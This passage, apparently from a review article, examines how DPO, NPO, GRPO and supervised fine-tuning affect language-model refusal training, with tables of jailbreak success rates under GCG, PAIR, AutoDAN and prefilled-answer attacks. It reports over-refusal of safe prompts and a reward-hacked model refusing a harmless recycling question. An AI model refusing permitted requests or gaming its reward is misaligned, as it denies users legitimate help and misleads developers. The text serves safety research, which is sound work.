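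In most of these pairs the penalized text was itself a refusal, so the experiment is a poor test of penalizing harmful completions, though it does test well what happens when a developer builds preference pairs automatically from a model that is already fairly safe. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates fell in both cases. The drop with non-refusal pairs is less surprising, because those pairs mark a compliant answer as preferred.

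### Why similar answers drag each other down

To find the cause, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt and one-token answers. The prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred words, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times for each pair of words.

Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" even more, from 0.99 to 0.03, but this did no harm because the gains went to "yes" and other spellings of the same word. Probability moved to words of opposite meaning in the pairs whose two words meant nearly the same thing.

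A language model turns the prompt and the answer so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. It also stores a vector for every token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the hidden vector. When training raises one token's logit relative to another's, it moves the hidden vector in the direction of the first token's vector minus the second's, so whatever the two token vectors have in common cancels out.

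Here is an invented case with two coordinates, one for disagreement and one for emphasis. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1.5, 1) and "Yes" (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, −1), which points away from emphasis but also a little away from disagreement. Moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the logits by −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". If the three words started at 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, they end at 0.42, 0.02 and 0.56. "No" was 6 times as likely as "Never" and is now 21 times as likely, so the loss has improved, and the model's favourite answer is "Yes". (Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes "No" back up. Displacement happens when the first effect is the stronger one.)

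For answers of many tokens, the hidden vectors along the answers matter as well. Razin and colleagues condensed their theory into a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors across all positions of the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A high score means that this particular model represents the two answers similarly.

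They tested the score on two public preference datasets, training separately on groups of 512 pairs taken from five points of the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. The higher a group's score, the more probability the preferred answers lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers gained probability. Two simpler measures failed to predict the loss: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and a comparison of only the two answers' final hidden vectors. So a developer can't reliably use wording to identify the pairs that cause the loss.

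The raw score also rises with the length of the rejected answer, because nearly all hidden vectors in these models have positive dot products with one another. For the safety experiment, the researchers averaged the vectors instead of adding them up.

### How a penalty on unlikely text strengthens the likeliest text

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) consider the penalty alone and find a different mechanism, which they call the squeezing effect. It can be derived from the softmax in a few lines.

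Take one position in an answer, and let p be the probability of each token there. As in the earlier four-answer example, a gradient ascent step of size η against token y changes its logit by −η(1 − p_y) and that of every other token i by +ηpᵢ. Each token's probability is therefore multiplied by a growth factor, exp(ηpᵢ) for the others and exp(−η(1 − p_y)) for y. The softmax then divides everything by

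S = the average of all the growth factors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities

A token gains only if its own factor is above that average. A rising logit is not enough.

Suppose the first word of a model's answer is "Sorry" with probability 0.70, "Here" with 0.20, "Sure" with just under 0.10 and "Step" with 0.0001. Suppose a developer then penalizes "Step" with η = 1.

| First word | Before | Growth factor | After |
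|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.70 | 2.01 | 0.80 |
| Here | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.14 |
| Sure | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Step (penalized) | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.00002 |

Only "Sorry" has a factor above the average of 1.76, so it was the only word to gain probability. Nearly all of its 0.10 gain came from two words that the developer never mentioned, because the penalized word, "Step", had almost no probability to lose. When the penalized word is common, its low factor pulls the average down. If "Step" had started at 0.40 and the others at 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, the average would have been almost exactly 1 and the other three words would all have gained.

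Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a simple classifier with a softmax output, penalizing an option always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely remaining option. They describe the rest as tendencies. The squeezing gets stronger when the model already puts most of its probability on one option, when the penalized option is already rare, and when the training steps are large. The first condition is common because a pretrained language model usually concentrates its probability on a few tokens out of tens of thousands.

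How much probability moves depends on the loss. The unlikelihood loss weights each token by its odds, so its push on "Step" would be about one ten-thousandth as strong and would move little probability. NPO and DPO lack this protection at the start of training, because their weights depend on how far the answer has moved from the reference model, not on how unlikely it was to begin with. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, also traces the squeezing under DPO to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model was already very unlikely to write. It finds that DPO's weighting often doesn't reduce their gradient enough.

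Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many other texts, including rephrasings of both answers, answers to other questions and random English sentences. During DPO, none of the answers they tracked became more likely. To find the missing probability, they took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. The summed log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. Under SFT, the log-probability of the answers used for training rose more slowly, from −130 to −90.

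The most likely tokens may not form a sensible answer when strung together. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why models sometimes repeat the same phrase after long preference training.

### A disagreement about the cause

Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing explains displacement. They prove that in Ren and Sutherland's simple setting, with fixed hidden vectors and one-token answers, DPO never makes the preferred answer less likely, because the upward push on that answer cancels the squeeze. In their view, displacement requires the hidden vectors to change.

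Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when both act on the same context, but they argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ. In an ordinary pair, the contexts soon differ. A refusal and a set of instructions share the prompt, but after the first differing word the model predicts the next token from different text, so no preferred answer offsets the penalty at those positions.

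I find no experiment in either paper that separates the two mechanisms in a full-size model, and both could operate at once.

The dispute hardly matters for a penalty used without a preferred answer, as in gradient ascent or NPO, because nothing counteracts the squeeze.

### Refusals, nonsense or another harmful answer

Penalizing "Step" made the model safer only because "Sorry" was already the most likely word. If the starting probabilities of "Sorry" and "Here" were swapped, the same update would lower the probability of "Sorry" from 0.20 to 0.14. This kind of penalty therefore helps most when the model is already likely to refuse, which is when the penalty is least needed.

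All three outcomes have occurred. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, the removed probability went to harmful answers. When the Tsinghua group removed the refusal examples from its method, the probability went to nonsense, and the model produced "useruseruser". In a further run by Razin and colleagues, on filtered data, the probability went to other refusals, so the refusal rate rose even though the preferred refusals lost probability.

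The training before the penalty also affects the outcome. Ren and Sutherland found that the longer they ran SFT before DPO, the faster the tracked answers lost probability afterwards. SFT had made the model's most likely answers more likely and the rejected answers less likely, and both changes strengthen the squeeze. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also cites earlier work in which DPO's behaviour depended strongly on its SFT starting point. But Razin and colleagues observed displacement in base models too, so SFT isn't necessary for it. In OLMo-1B without SFT, 100 steps of training on "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "No" by 0.86 and that of the same word preceded by a space by 0.13.

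The removed probability can go to different tokens at different points in a run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never" with IPO, a close relative of DPO, the wrong answer, "Yes", had gained 0.50 in probability on average after 25 steps. After 100 steps, nearly all the probability had moved to a lower-case "no".

### Later work and larger models

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly treat displacement as established and debate its causes. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven works that report that DPO pushes the probability of both answers towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, who designed DOOR, also saw DPO lower the probability of safe tokens.

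*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports experiments in which training on one pair also shifted the probability of answers with similar meaning. With many pairs, these effects interfered with one another. Refusal data seem especially prone to this because refusals are so uniform that the preferred answer to one prompt may be almost identical to the rejected answer to another. The theory of Razin and colleagues predicts a larger fall in probability in that case.

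It is unclear whether displacement is less severe in larger models. *LeanPO* (2025), which studies displacement in models that process video, lists limited model capacity among the causes that earlier researchers proposed. If capacity were the main cause, larger models should show less displacement. But Llama-3-8B showed the largest single fall in the one-prompt tests, even though it had only one example to learn. The refusal experiments also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models that developers now train. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement usually does harm, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully on many models, including Llama 3.

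### The remedies and their costs

Razin and colleagues compared several remedies on their refusal data. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred answers during training.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO plus an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled answers from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |
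| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The simplest remedy adds the ordinary imitation loss on the preferred answer, so that widening the gap between the two answers is no longer enough to minimize the loss. This reversed the fall in the preferred answer's probability and prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. One likely reason is that where both sampled answers complied with the request, the imitation loss trained the model to imitate the better of two harmful answers. It also adds another coefficient to tune and ties the model more closely to the particular refusals in the data.

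DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, belongs to the same family. It modifies the DPO loss to protect the preferred answer's probability. Pal and colleagues attributed displacement to pairs of answers that differ by only a few edits, and they showed in controlled settings that such pairs can cause it. On ordinary preference data, though, edit distance was one of the two measures that failed to predict displacement. This weakens their account of which pairs cause it, but not the case for DPO-Positive, since a term that supports the preferred answer works against the fall in its probability whatever the cause.

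Filtering by CHES raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, but it discarded 95% of the data. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, and beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset, and a developer has to repeat it for each new model because the score depends on the model's own hidden vectors. A filter that skips this computation may work for refusal training. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, so dropping every pair whose answers share a label should remove many of the same examples. BSO's filter would not drop all of these pairs, because it keeps pairs of two safe answers.

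The filtered runs also show why the preferred answer's probability is a poor measure of safety. It fell by 45.7 and 27.7 while the models refused more often, so a developer who relied on it alone would have rejected the better remedy.

Early stopping is easy to implement, but the right moment is hard to find. In one of Ren and Sutherland's pipelines, AI judges preferred the model after four passes of DPO to the same model after two or six. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the four-pass model over the two-pass model in 69% of comparisons and over the six-pass model in 63%. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 55% and 53%. Stopping too soon loses part of the benefit, and the training loss doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps improving while the probability of the preferred answer falls. For safety training, the refusal rate on held-out prompts is a better signal.

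That pipeline included Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which runs SFT on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer rare, so penalizing them causes less squeezing. The judges slightly preferred the ordinary model before DPO, but after four passes they preferred the one trained on both answers in 69% and 60% of comparisons. The method suits data where both answers are reasonable and one is merely better. With refusal pairs, it would mean training the model to write the harmful completions and then relying on the penalty to undo all of that training.

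## Whose harmful answers are penalized: collected examples or the model's own

Penalizing a text can remove only the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model answers the question about the scooter's GPS tracker with its own instructions half the time. A developer instead penalizes instructions written by another model, which this model would produce once in a million attempts. Even if training makes that text a thousand times rarer, it frees less than a millionth of the total probability. The model's own instructions become less likely only if the weight changes that suppress the penalized text also suppress them.

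Answers sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data, and answers from any other source are off-policy data. The difference is one of degree because the model changes as it trains, so answers sampled once, before training starts, are fully on-policy only for the first step.

Fresh sampling changes the outcome of the earlier four-answer example. There, ten steps of NPO on harmful answer A left its paraphrase B as the most likely answer, at 0.63. Suppose the developer instead samples from the model at every step and applies plain gradient ascent to whatever harmful answer comes up. Let H be the total probability of the harmful answers. Averaged over many samples, a step of size one changes the logit of an answer with probability p by

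−p × (1 − H) if the answer is harmful, and +p × H if it is harmless

The first step lowers A's logit by 0.125 and B's by 0.0625, and raises the refusal's by 0.15. After ten steps, the refusal has a probability of 0.80, A has 0.09, B has 0.07 and the other text has 0.04. The refusal gains probability even though the loss has no term for it, because the model samples the paraphrase and the loss then penalizes it.

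This works only if a judge recognizes B as harmful and the refusal is the most likely harmless answer. If the other text is nonsense and starts with a probability of 0.20, while the refusal starts at 0.05, the nonsense ends at 0.80.

Fresh sampling also misses harmful answers that the model rarely writes during training. If a model refuses a training prompt 999 times in 1,000, a batch of eight samples contains a harmful answer less than 1% of the time. A jailbreak might still draw out that answer. Collected harmful text can cover such cases, which is the best argument for using it.

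### From collected pairs to reinforcement learning

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) classify training methods by whether they sample new answers from the model during training and whether they lower the probability of any answers. The distinction is useful because developers often change both at once.

| | Only raises good answers | Also lowers bad answers |
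|---|---|---|
| Collected answers | Imitating preferred answers | DPO |
| Fresh samples | Imitating the model's own best answers | Online DPO, reinforcement learning |

Online DPO samples several answers to a prompt during training, ranks them with a reward model, and pairs a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. Reinforcement learning skips the pairing and uses the scores directly. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's weight is

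(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose six of eight answers are refusals that score 1 and two are harmful answers that score 0. Each refusal gets a weight of +0.58 and each harmful answer gets −1.73. A negative weight means the training step penalizes that answer, so every low-scoring sample is penalized. If all eight answers are refusals, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

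However, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* points out that when a learned reward model supplies the scores, the same answer can get a positive or a negative weight depending on the rest of the batch. If four harmful answers score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, training makes the last one more likely. Training also penalizes a plain refusal when the other answers in the batch are refusals with higher scores.

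### When a penalty beat imitation

Tajwar and colleagues tested when fresh sampling and penalties are worth the effort by building tasks in which they controlled how often the starting model gave good answers. In one task, shorter answers were better, but the model rarely wrote very short ones. In another, the best answers were closest to the average length in the data, which the model already tended to write.

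On the first task, DPO did much better than imitating the preferred answers from the same pairs, but on the second the two performed about equally. Similarly, fresh sampling clearly helped when good answers were rare but had little effect when they were common.

The researchers then combined the penalty with fresh samples by using online DPO. When good answers were rare, online DPO learned faster and ended up better than DPO on collected pairs, which uses only the penalty. It also beat imitation of the model's own better answers, which uses only fresh samples. Adding either one to the other therefore improved the results.

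Tajwar and colleagues also compared DPO with imitation on ordinary chat data, using the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. DPO improved the average score more for both models. The probability of the preferred answers fell for Pythia and rose for Mistral. They attribute this difference to Mistral's greater capacity and to pairs whose answers differed more in meaning.

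Training a model that complies with nearly every harmful request resembles the first task, because the model rarely produces the refusals it needs to learn. By analogy, such a model should benefit from a penalty, while a model that already refuses most such requests might need only imitation. However, none of the experiments used safety data or varied the quality of the reward model, and harm is much harder to score than length.

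### Learning from wrong answers alone

The study of negative reinforcement tested a penalty without any positive examples. Two Qwen models wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and a program checked the final results. One training run used only the correct answers, and another used only the wrong ones. The table shows the share of test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

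| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO, both kinds | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Penalizing wrong answers therefore worked slightly better than reinforcing correct ones, and it kept the model's answers varied. Reinforcing correct answers concentrated probability on the solutions the model had already found.

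For safety, this is evidence that a penalty alone need not reduce a model to gibberish, although it did when the Tsinghua group penalized collected harmful text without refusals. Sampling the model's own answers may be part of the reason, since a model that stops making a mistake stops being penalized for it. But performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone. Keeping the correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight avoided this decline.

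The success rates don't carry over to harmful requests. The untrained model already solved 63.2% of the problems on its first attempt, but a model that complies with 98% of harmful requests produces few refusals that could gain the probability the penalty removes from harmful answers.

Variety in a model's answers helps in math but is a risk in safety, because someone with 256 attempts at a problem needs only one correct answer, and an attacker likewise needs only one harmful one. Even with a single attempt, the model trained on wrong answers failed on 24.3% of problems, which would be a poor result for a safety method. The researchers also tested only Qwen models, which they chose for their strong reasoning. In addition, a program can check a sum far more reliably than a judge can recognize harm.

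Rejected answers may not have to come from the model itself if they resemble what it might write. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), which is also about reasoning, cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The paper's own method trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

### Safety pairs from the model and from stronger models

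In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the answers' source directly on safety data. They gave six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same initial fine-tuning, then ran DPO on answer pairs for the same 10,000 prompts, changing only where the answers came from. They measured how often jailbreak prompts produced an answer that GPT-4o rated as maximally harmful.

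The safest models were trained on pairs in which the model had written both answers and a reward model had picked the best and the worst. Models trained on pairs picked from the pooled answers of six or eleven models were less safe. The least safe were trained on pairs in which a stronger model's answer, such as GPT-4o's, was always preferred over the model's own. The source of the pairs made almost no difference on general benchmarks.

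The worst setup also penalized the model's own text, so on-policy rejected answers are not enough. With GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. Wang and colleagues infer that the model learned to tell GPT-4o's answers from its own by style. DPO gives a pair less weight as the loss on it approaches zero, so after those steps the model could learn almost nothing more from the pairs, whether or not it had learned anything about harm.

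Mislabelling may have contributed. The basic version of that setup always labelled the model's own answer as rejected, so training could penalize a good refusal. Mislabelling cannot explain the whole pattern, because the pooled pairs went through a reward model and still did worse than the self-generated ones.

The result seems to conflict with the SORRY-Bench experiment, where DPO on self-generated pairs made two models refuse less. But most of those pairs contained two refusals, while Wang and colleagues paired the extremes of a larger set of answers, so their pairs were more likely to contain one safe answer and one unsafe one.

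### A Portuguese model that DPO did not change

A small Brazilian project had no success with DPO from any source. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe the safety training of a 1.72-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese, which complied with nearly all harmful requests after instruction fine-tuning. They made three attempts with DPO over two generations of the model:

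- Pairs from an existing collection, with no answers by the model itself, brought no improvement. The report gives no figures.
- Pairs of a good refusal and a harmful answer that the model had actually given left it refusing 0 of 16 held-out requests.
- About 28,400 third-party pairs, along with a second public dataset, also failed to make the newer model safer. Again, there are no figures.

The on-policy attempt's failure is less striking given that its training was far from finished. The researchers describe its training metrics as near-perfect, with an accuracy of about 1.0 and a margin of 1.03. But accuracy here means only that the gap between the two answers moved in the right direction in nearly every pair, and the margin has no maximum. At a margin of 1.03, DPO still applies more than half of its initial weight.

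The reported rewards show that the penalty had little effect. With β = 0.1, they imply that a typical harmful answer had become only about six times less likely, while a typical refusal had become about 4,900 times more likely. For a 100-token answer, a factor of six is an average drop of about 2% in each token's probability. A refusal that started with a probability of one in a million would have reached only about one in 200. The run lasted 153 steps, and a longer run or a higher learning rate might have changed the model's behavior. Menezes and colleagues blame the model's strong tendency to comply and the small dataset, and they warn developers not to trust the reward margin without reading freely generated answers.

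They then switched to imitation, training the final model on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to benign requests and 1,700 general examples. It refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests, up from about 1–3% before this stage. It also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. A model trained on an earlier mix with only 10.6% general data had refused every harmful request in a small test, but also half of the harmless ones.

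The gap between 0 of 16 and 97.2% is far too large to be chance, even though 0 of 16 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%. But the comparison between DPO and SFT isn't fair, because the on-policy DPO attempt used the first generation of the model and the 97.2% came from the second. The researchers also tuned the SFT data over three rounds and an additional series of tests, but report only two short runs for on-policy DPO. The DPO attempts differed from each other in both model and data, so they can't show which source of pairs is better.

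The researchers also found a fault in their automatic judge. Claude, which scored answers on a general benchmark, declined to rate any answer to two of the six safety questions, so the safety average had been based on four questions without anyone noticing. The fault doesn't affect the 97.2%, which comes from a check for refusal phrases. The researchers read the six answers that the check had not counted as refusals and reported that four were refusals in unusual wording and one was a real failure, which leaves one unexplained. They describe no similar audit of the answers that the check did count, so a reply that opened with an apology and then helped could have been counted as a refusal.

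### The same prompts under SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning did best in a more even comparison by Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. Every run started from the same lightly trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and used the same prompts and about the same amount of computation.

For SFT, the model imitated eight answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, including the reasoning before each answer. For DPO, a reward model ranked eight answers into four pairs, and the loss included an SFT term. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers of its own per prompt, and GRPO scored them using one reward for safety on harmful prompts and another for helpfulness on harmless ones. The researchers repeated each method with harmful prompts making up between 10% and 90% of the data.

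Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts. Even without reasoning, reinforcement learning resisted attacks better than SFT with reasoning, averaged over four kinds of attack. Adding harmful prompts to the training data made the models trained by reinforcement learning safer, but also made them refuse more harmless prompts. It barely affected the models trained by SFT or DPO.

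The average result did not hold for both attacks. SFT with reasoning was safer than reinforcement learning without reasoning against GCG, which adds optimized suffixes to prompts, but less safe against PAIR, which rewrites the prompts. Among answers that completed their reasoning normally, the full method resisted 94.5% of PAIR attacks and 92.8% of GCG attacks, compared with 73.0% and 82.7% for SFT.

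DPO includes a penalty but still responded to the data much as SFT did, so a penalty alone cannot explain the advantage of reinforcement learning. Sampling fresh answers from the model during training is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The SFT runs also imitated a different model's text, and *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that the safety gains from imitation depend heavily on how well the data match the model family. Kim and colleagues don't report the two runs that would separate these causes, online DPO and imitation of the model's own highest-scoring answers.

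*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result. It trains Qwen2.5 base models on a dataset of compliant answers and refusals. At 7 billion parameters, GRPO scored 32.1 for robustness and DPO scored 37.5 (higher is better), and the gap was wider at 1.5 billion. Only half of that score measures harmful answers, and the 7-billion-parameter results on that half were mixed. The GRPO model gave harmful answers to GCG attacks more often than the DPO model (62.2% against 37.2%), but less often to a second set of harmful prompts (66.5% against 78.9%).

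The reward probably accounts for much of the disagreement. *f-GRPO and Beyond* used one general reward model for everything, and in one example, the smaller model trained with GRPO refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer intended. Kim and colleagues had seen the same collapse into refusal in early runs on harmful prompts alone, and prevented it by adding harmless prompts with a separate reward.

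*f-GRPO and Beyond* also comes closer to isolating the effect of fresh sampling, because it applies six penalty formulas to collected pairs, to fresh samples and to an equal mixture of both. At 7 billion parameters, all six formulas gave higher robustness with collected pairs than with fresh samples. However, the source of the labels also differed. The collected pairs were already sorted into compliance and refusal, while the fresh samples depended on the faulty reward model for their labels.

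The mixture beat collected pairs alone for four of the six formulas at 7 billion parameters, but for only two at 1.5 billion. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, also reports that training was significantly more stable with added off-policy samples than with fresh ones alone.

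## Transfer to new harmful requests and disguised prompts

Zhang and colleagues directly compared imitating refusals with penalizing harmful completions, using separate sets of 100 HarmBench requests for training and testing. The training data contained no jailbreaks, so the test combined new requests with new disguises.

For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal with reasons, and an uncensored version of Llama 3 wrote a harmful answer. The researchers checked both by hand. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with six methods, always using the same 1,000 ordinary conversations as retain data. The methods were imitation of the refusals, DPO with a large β, DPO with a small β, an NPO-style penalty combined with imitation of the refusals, RMU, and circuit breakers. The last two disrupt a model's internal states on harmful text. The researchers also trained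 a control model on the retain data alone.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 on the 100 unseen requests. All columns except perplexity are percentages. The handwritten jailbreaks are ten fixed templates, and over-refusal is the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Plain request | Handwritten jailbreaks | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilled answer | Perplexity of harmful answers | Over-refusal |
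|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain data only | 25 | 67.8 | 91 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| Imitating refusals | 17 | 54.3 | 78 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 1.74 | 4.4 |
| DPO, large β | 0 | 24.1 | 42 | 34 | 48 | 12 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| DPO, small β | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 855,000 | 35.6 |
| NPO-style penalty plus refusals | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 589,000 | 29.6 |
| RMU | 0 | 0.5 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 33,700 | 11.6 |
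| Circuit breakers | 0 | 3.9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1,760,000 | 5.2 |

Training the model to imitate refusals barely helped when a request was disguised or the answer was prefilled, and between 54% and 88% of those attacks still succeeded. With the NPO-style penalty on harmful completions, between 0% and 15% succeeded.

Both methods had little trouble with new topics, a transfer that Zhang and colleagues call a ripple effect. When the researchers put the 100 training requests into the same handwritten jailbreaks, the penalized model complied with 0.1% and the imitation model with 56.0%, about the same as for unseen requests. Imitation failed on disguised requests even when the training data had included the underlying request and its refusal.

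The pattern also held for larger models. On Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, GCG attacks succeeded on 62–64% of unseen requests after training to imitate refusals, and on 1–5% after training with the NPO-style penalty and refusals. The researchers didn't report over-refusal for those models.

### Scattered prompts and clustered answers

To explain the gap, Zhang and colleagues examined the original Llama model's hidden vector at the last token of each text. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that reduces them to two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours close. Plain harmful questions formed one cluster, and the same questions inside jailbreak templates formed separate clusters. Harmful answers, processed without their prompts, grouped together and apart from harmless ones.

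On this account, a model trained to refuse one plainly worded harmful question learns to refuse others like it, but not disguised ones. Penalizing one harmful answer would instead make the whole cluster of harmful answers less likely, whatever the prompt.

Changes in the probabilities of individual tokens fit this account. A training answer about buying a gun illegally recommended a false ID. In an answer about getting past airport security that also recommended one, the probability of the phrase's marked token fell from 0.153 to less than one in five million. Probabilities also fell for wording the researchers classed as unseen. In an answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004.

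The t-SNE map is weaker evidence than it looks because distances between its clusters are unreliable. The harmful and harmless responses also answered different questions, so subject matter alone could explain their separation. The researchers didn't alter the clustering to see whether the transfer changed with it.

Their own Mistral results fit the account poorly. Imitating refusals cut compliance with plain unseen requests from 67% to 34%, and with handwritten jailbreaks from 74.2% to 27.3%. The training therefore carried over to handwritten disguises at least as well as to plain requests. AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR, which search for prompts that get past the model, still succeeded 65–84% of the time, but a defence can fail against such a search even if it handles most disguises.

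A penalty that spreads this easily might also damage harmless knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions close to the penalized material, such as one about legal uses of a VPN. After the NPO-style penalty, Llama gave detailed and useful answers to 97 of them and Mistral to 99. However, the same Llama model refused 29.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, which look more dangerous than these plainly innocent questions.

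### Harms without a fixed recipe

PAIR was the most successful attack on both models after training with the NPO-style penalty, succeeding 15% of the time on Llama and 26% on Mistral. Many of the successful attacks involved open-ended requests, such as arguing that people with disabilities burden the economy.

Zhang and colleagues looked for other weak spots by running GCG on the penalized Llama model with requests from AIR-Bench 2024, which is organized around regulations and company policies. They sampled 15 requests from each of 16 risk categories. Some failures involved implicit harms, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality, where the answer may contain no dangerous knowledge. In other failures, the harm depended on context or policy. For example, a chemical sprayer may be for crops or for an attack, and one developer may allow a dating script for young adults while another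 does not.

When an answer is fine in one context and harmful in another, the model has to judge the request, because suppressing the answer everywhere would also block legitimate uses. The researchers ran this test only on the penalized model, so the results don't show whether imitation would have done better. The category results are also imprecise, since three successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

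### Whether imitation got a fair test

After training, the imitation model still complied with 16 of the 100 training requests in their plain form, compared with 20 for the control. For Mistral, the counts were 25 and 63. The models had seen refusals for these same prompts, so the runs had not fitted their own training data. There were ten ordinary conversations for every refusal, and more refusals, more weight on them or a longer run might have produced a much stronger baseline. The Portuguese model Manacá, which imitated about fifteen times as many refusals, refused nearly all unseen plain requests, but that result doesn't measure how it handles disguised ones.

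The NPO-style runs also included refusals. Zhang and colleagues didn't report attack success rates for the version without them, so we can't tell from these results how much penalizing harmful completions and imitating refusals each contributed.

RMU and circuit breakers give indirect evidence, because neither loss contains any refusals. On Llama, no attack succeeded more than 11% of the time against either method, so disrupting the model's processing of harmful text can block most attacks by itself on that model. RMU was much less reliable on Mistral, where PAIR succeeded 52% of the time. Refusals are still useful for teaching the model what to write instead of harmful text, since the circuit-breaker models often produced gibberish under attack.

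The DPO runs show that including a penalty isn't enough. PAIR succeeded 48% of the time on Llama with the large β, but only 14% with the small β. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the suppression must go far enough, and they use perplexity to measure it. But perplexity is only a rough guide. With the large β it was barely higher than after imitation, yet the success rate of prefilled answers fell from 88% to 12%.

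The same uncensored model wrote both the harmful answers used for training and those used to measure perplexity. A penalized model could therefore score a very high perplexity just by avoiding the uncensored model's stock phrases. This matters less for the attack success rates, which depend on what the trained models write.

### Comparing methods at equal over-refusal

Llama refused 11 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts after imitation and 74 after the NPO-style penalty with refusals. Some of the penalty's advantage may therefore come from refusing more prompts in general, so a fair comparison has to hold over-refusal equal. Researchers could train models with each method at several strengths, plot attack success against over-refusal, and compare the methods at matching over-refusal rates.

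To estimate roughly how much indiscriminate refusal could explain, suppose the imitation model refused a random 26.4% of the prompts it would otherwise answer. Its over-refusal would rise from 4.4% to 29.6%, and the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks would fall from 54.3% to 40.0%, still far above the penalized model's 0.8%. But a model that becomes more cautious refuses suspicious prompts first, which could lower attack success much more than random refusal would.

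The Mistral runs are a better comparison. The table shows their results on unseen requests. The third column gives the highest attack success rate among AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Handwritten jailbreaks | Strongest automated attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain data only | 74.2% | 94% | 2.8% |
| Imitating refusals | 27.3% | 84% | 5.6% |
| DPO, large β | 7.7% | 41% | 17.6% |
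| DPO, small β | 0.4% | 25% | 24.4% |
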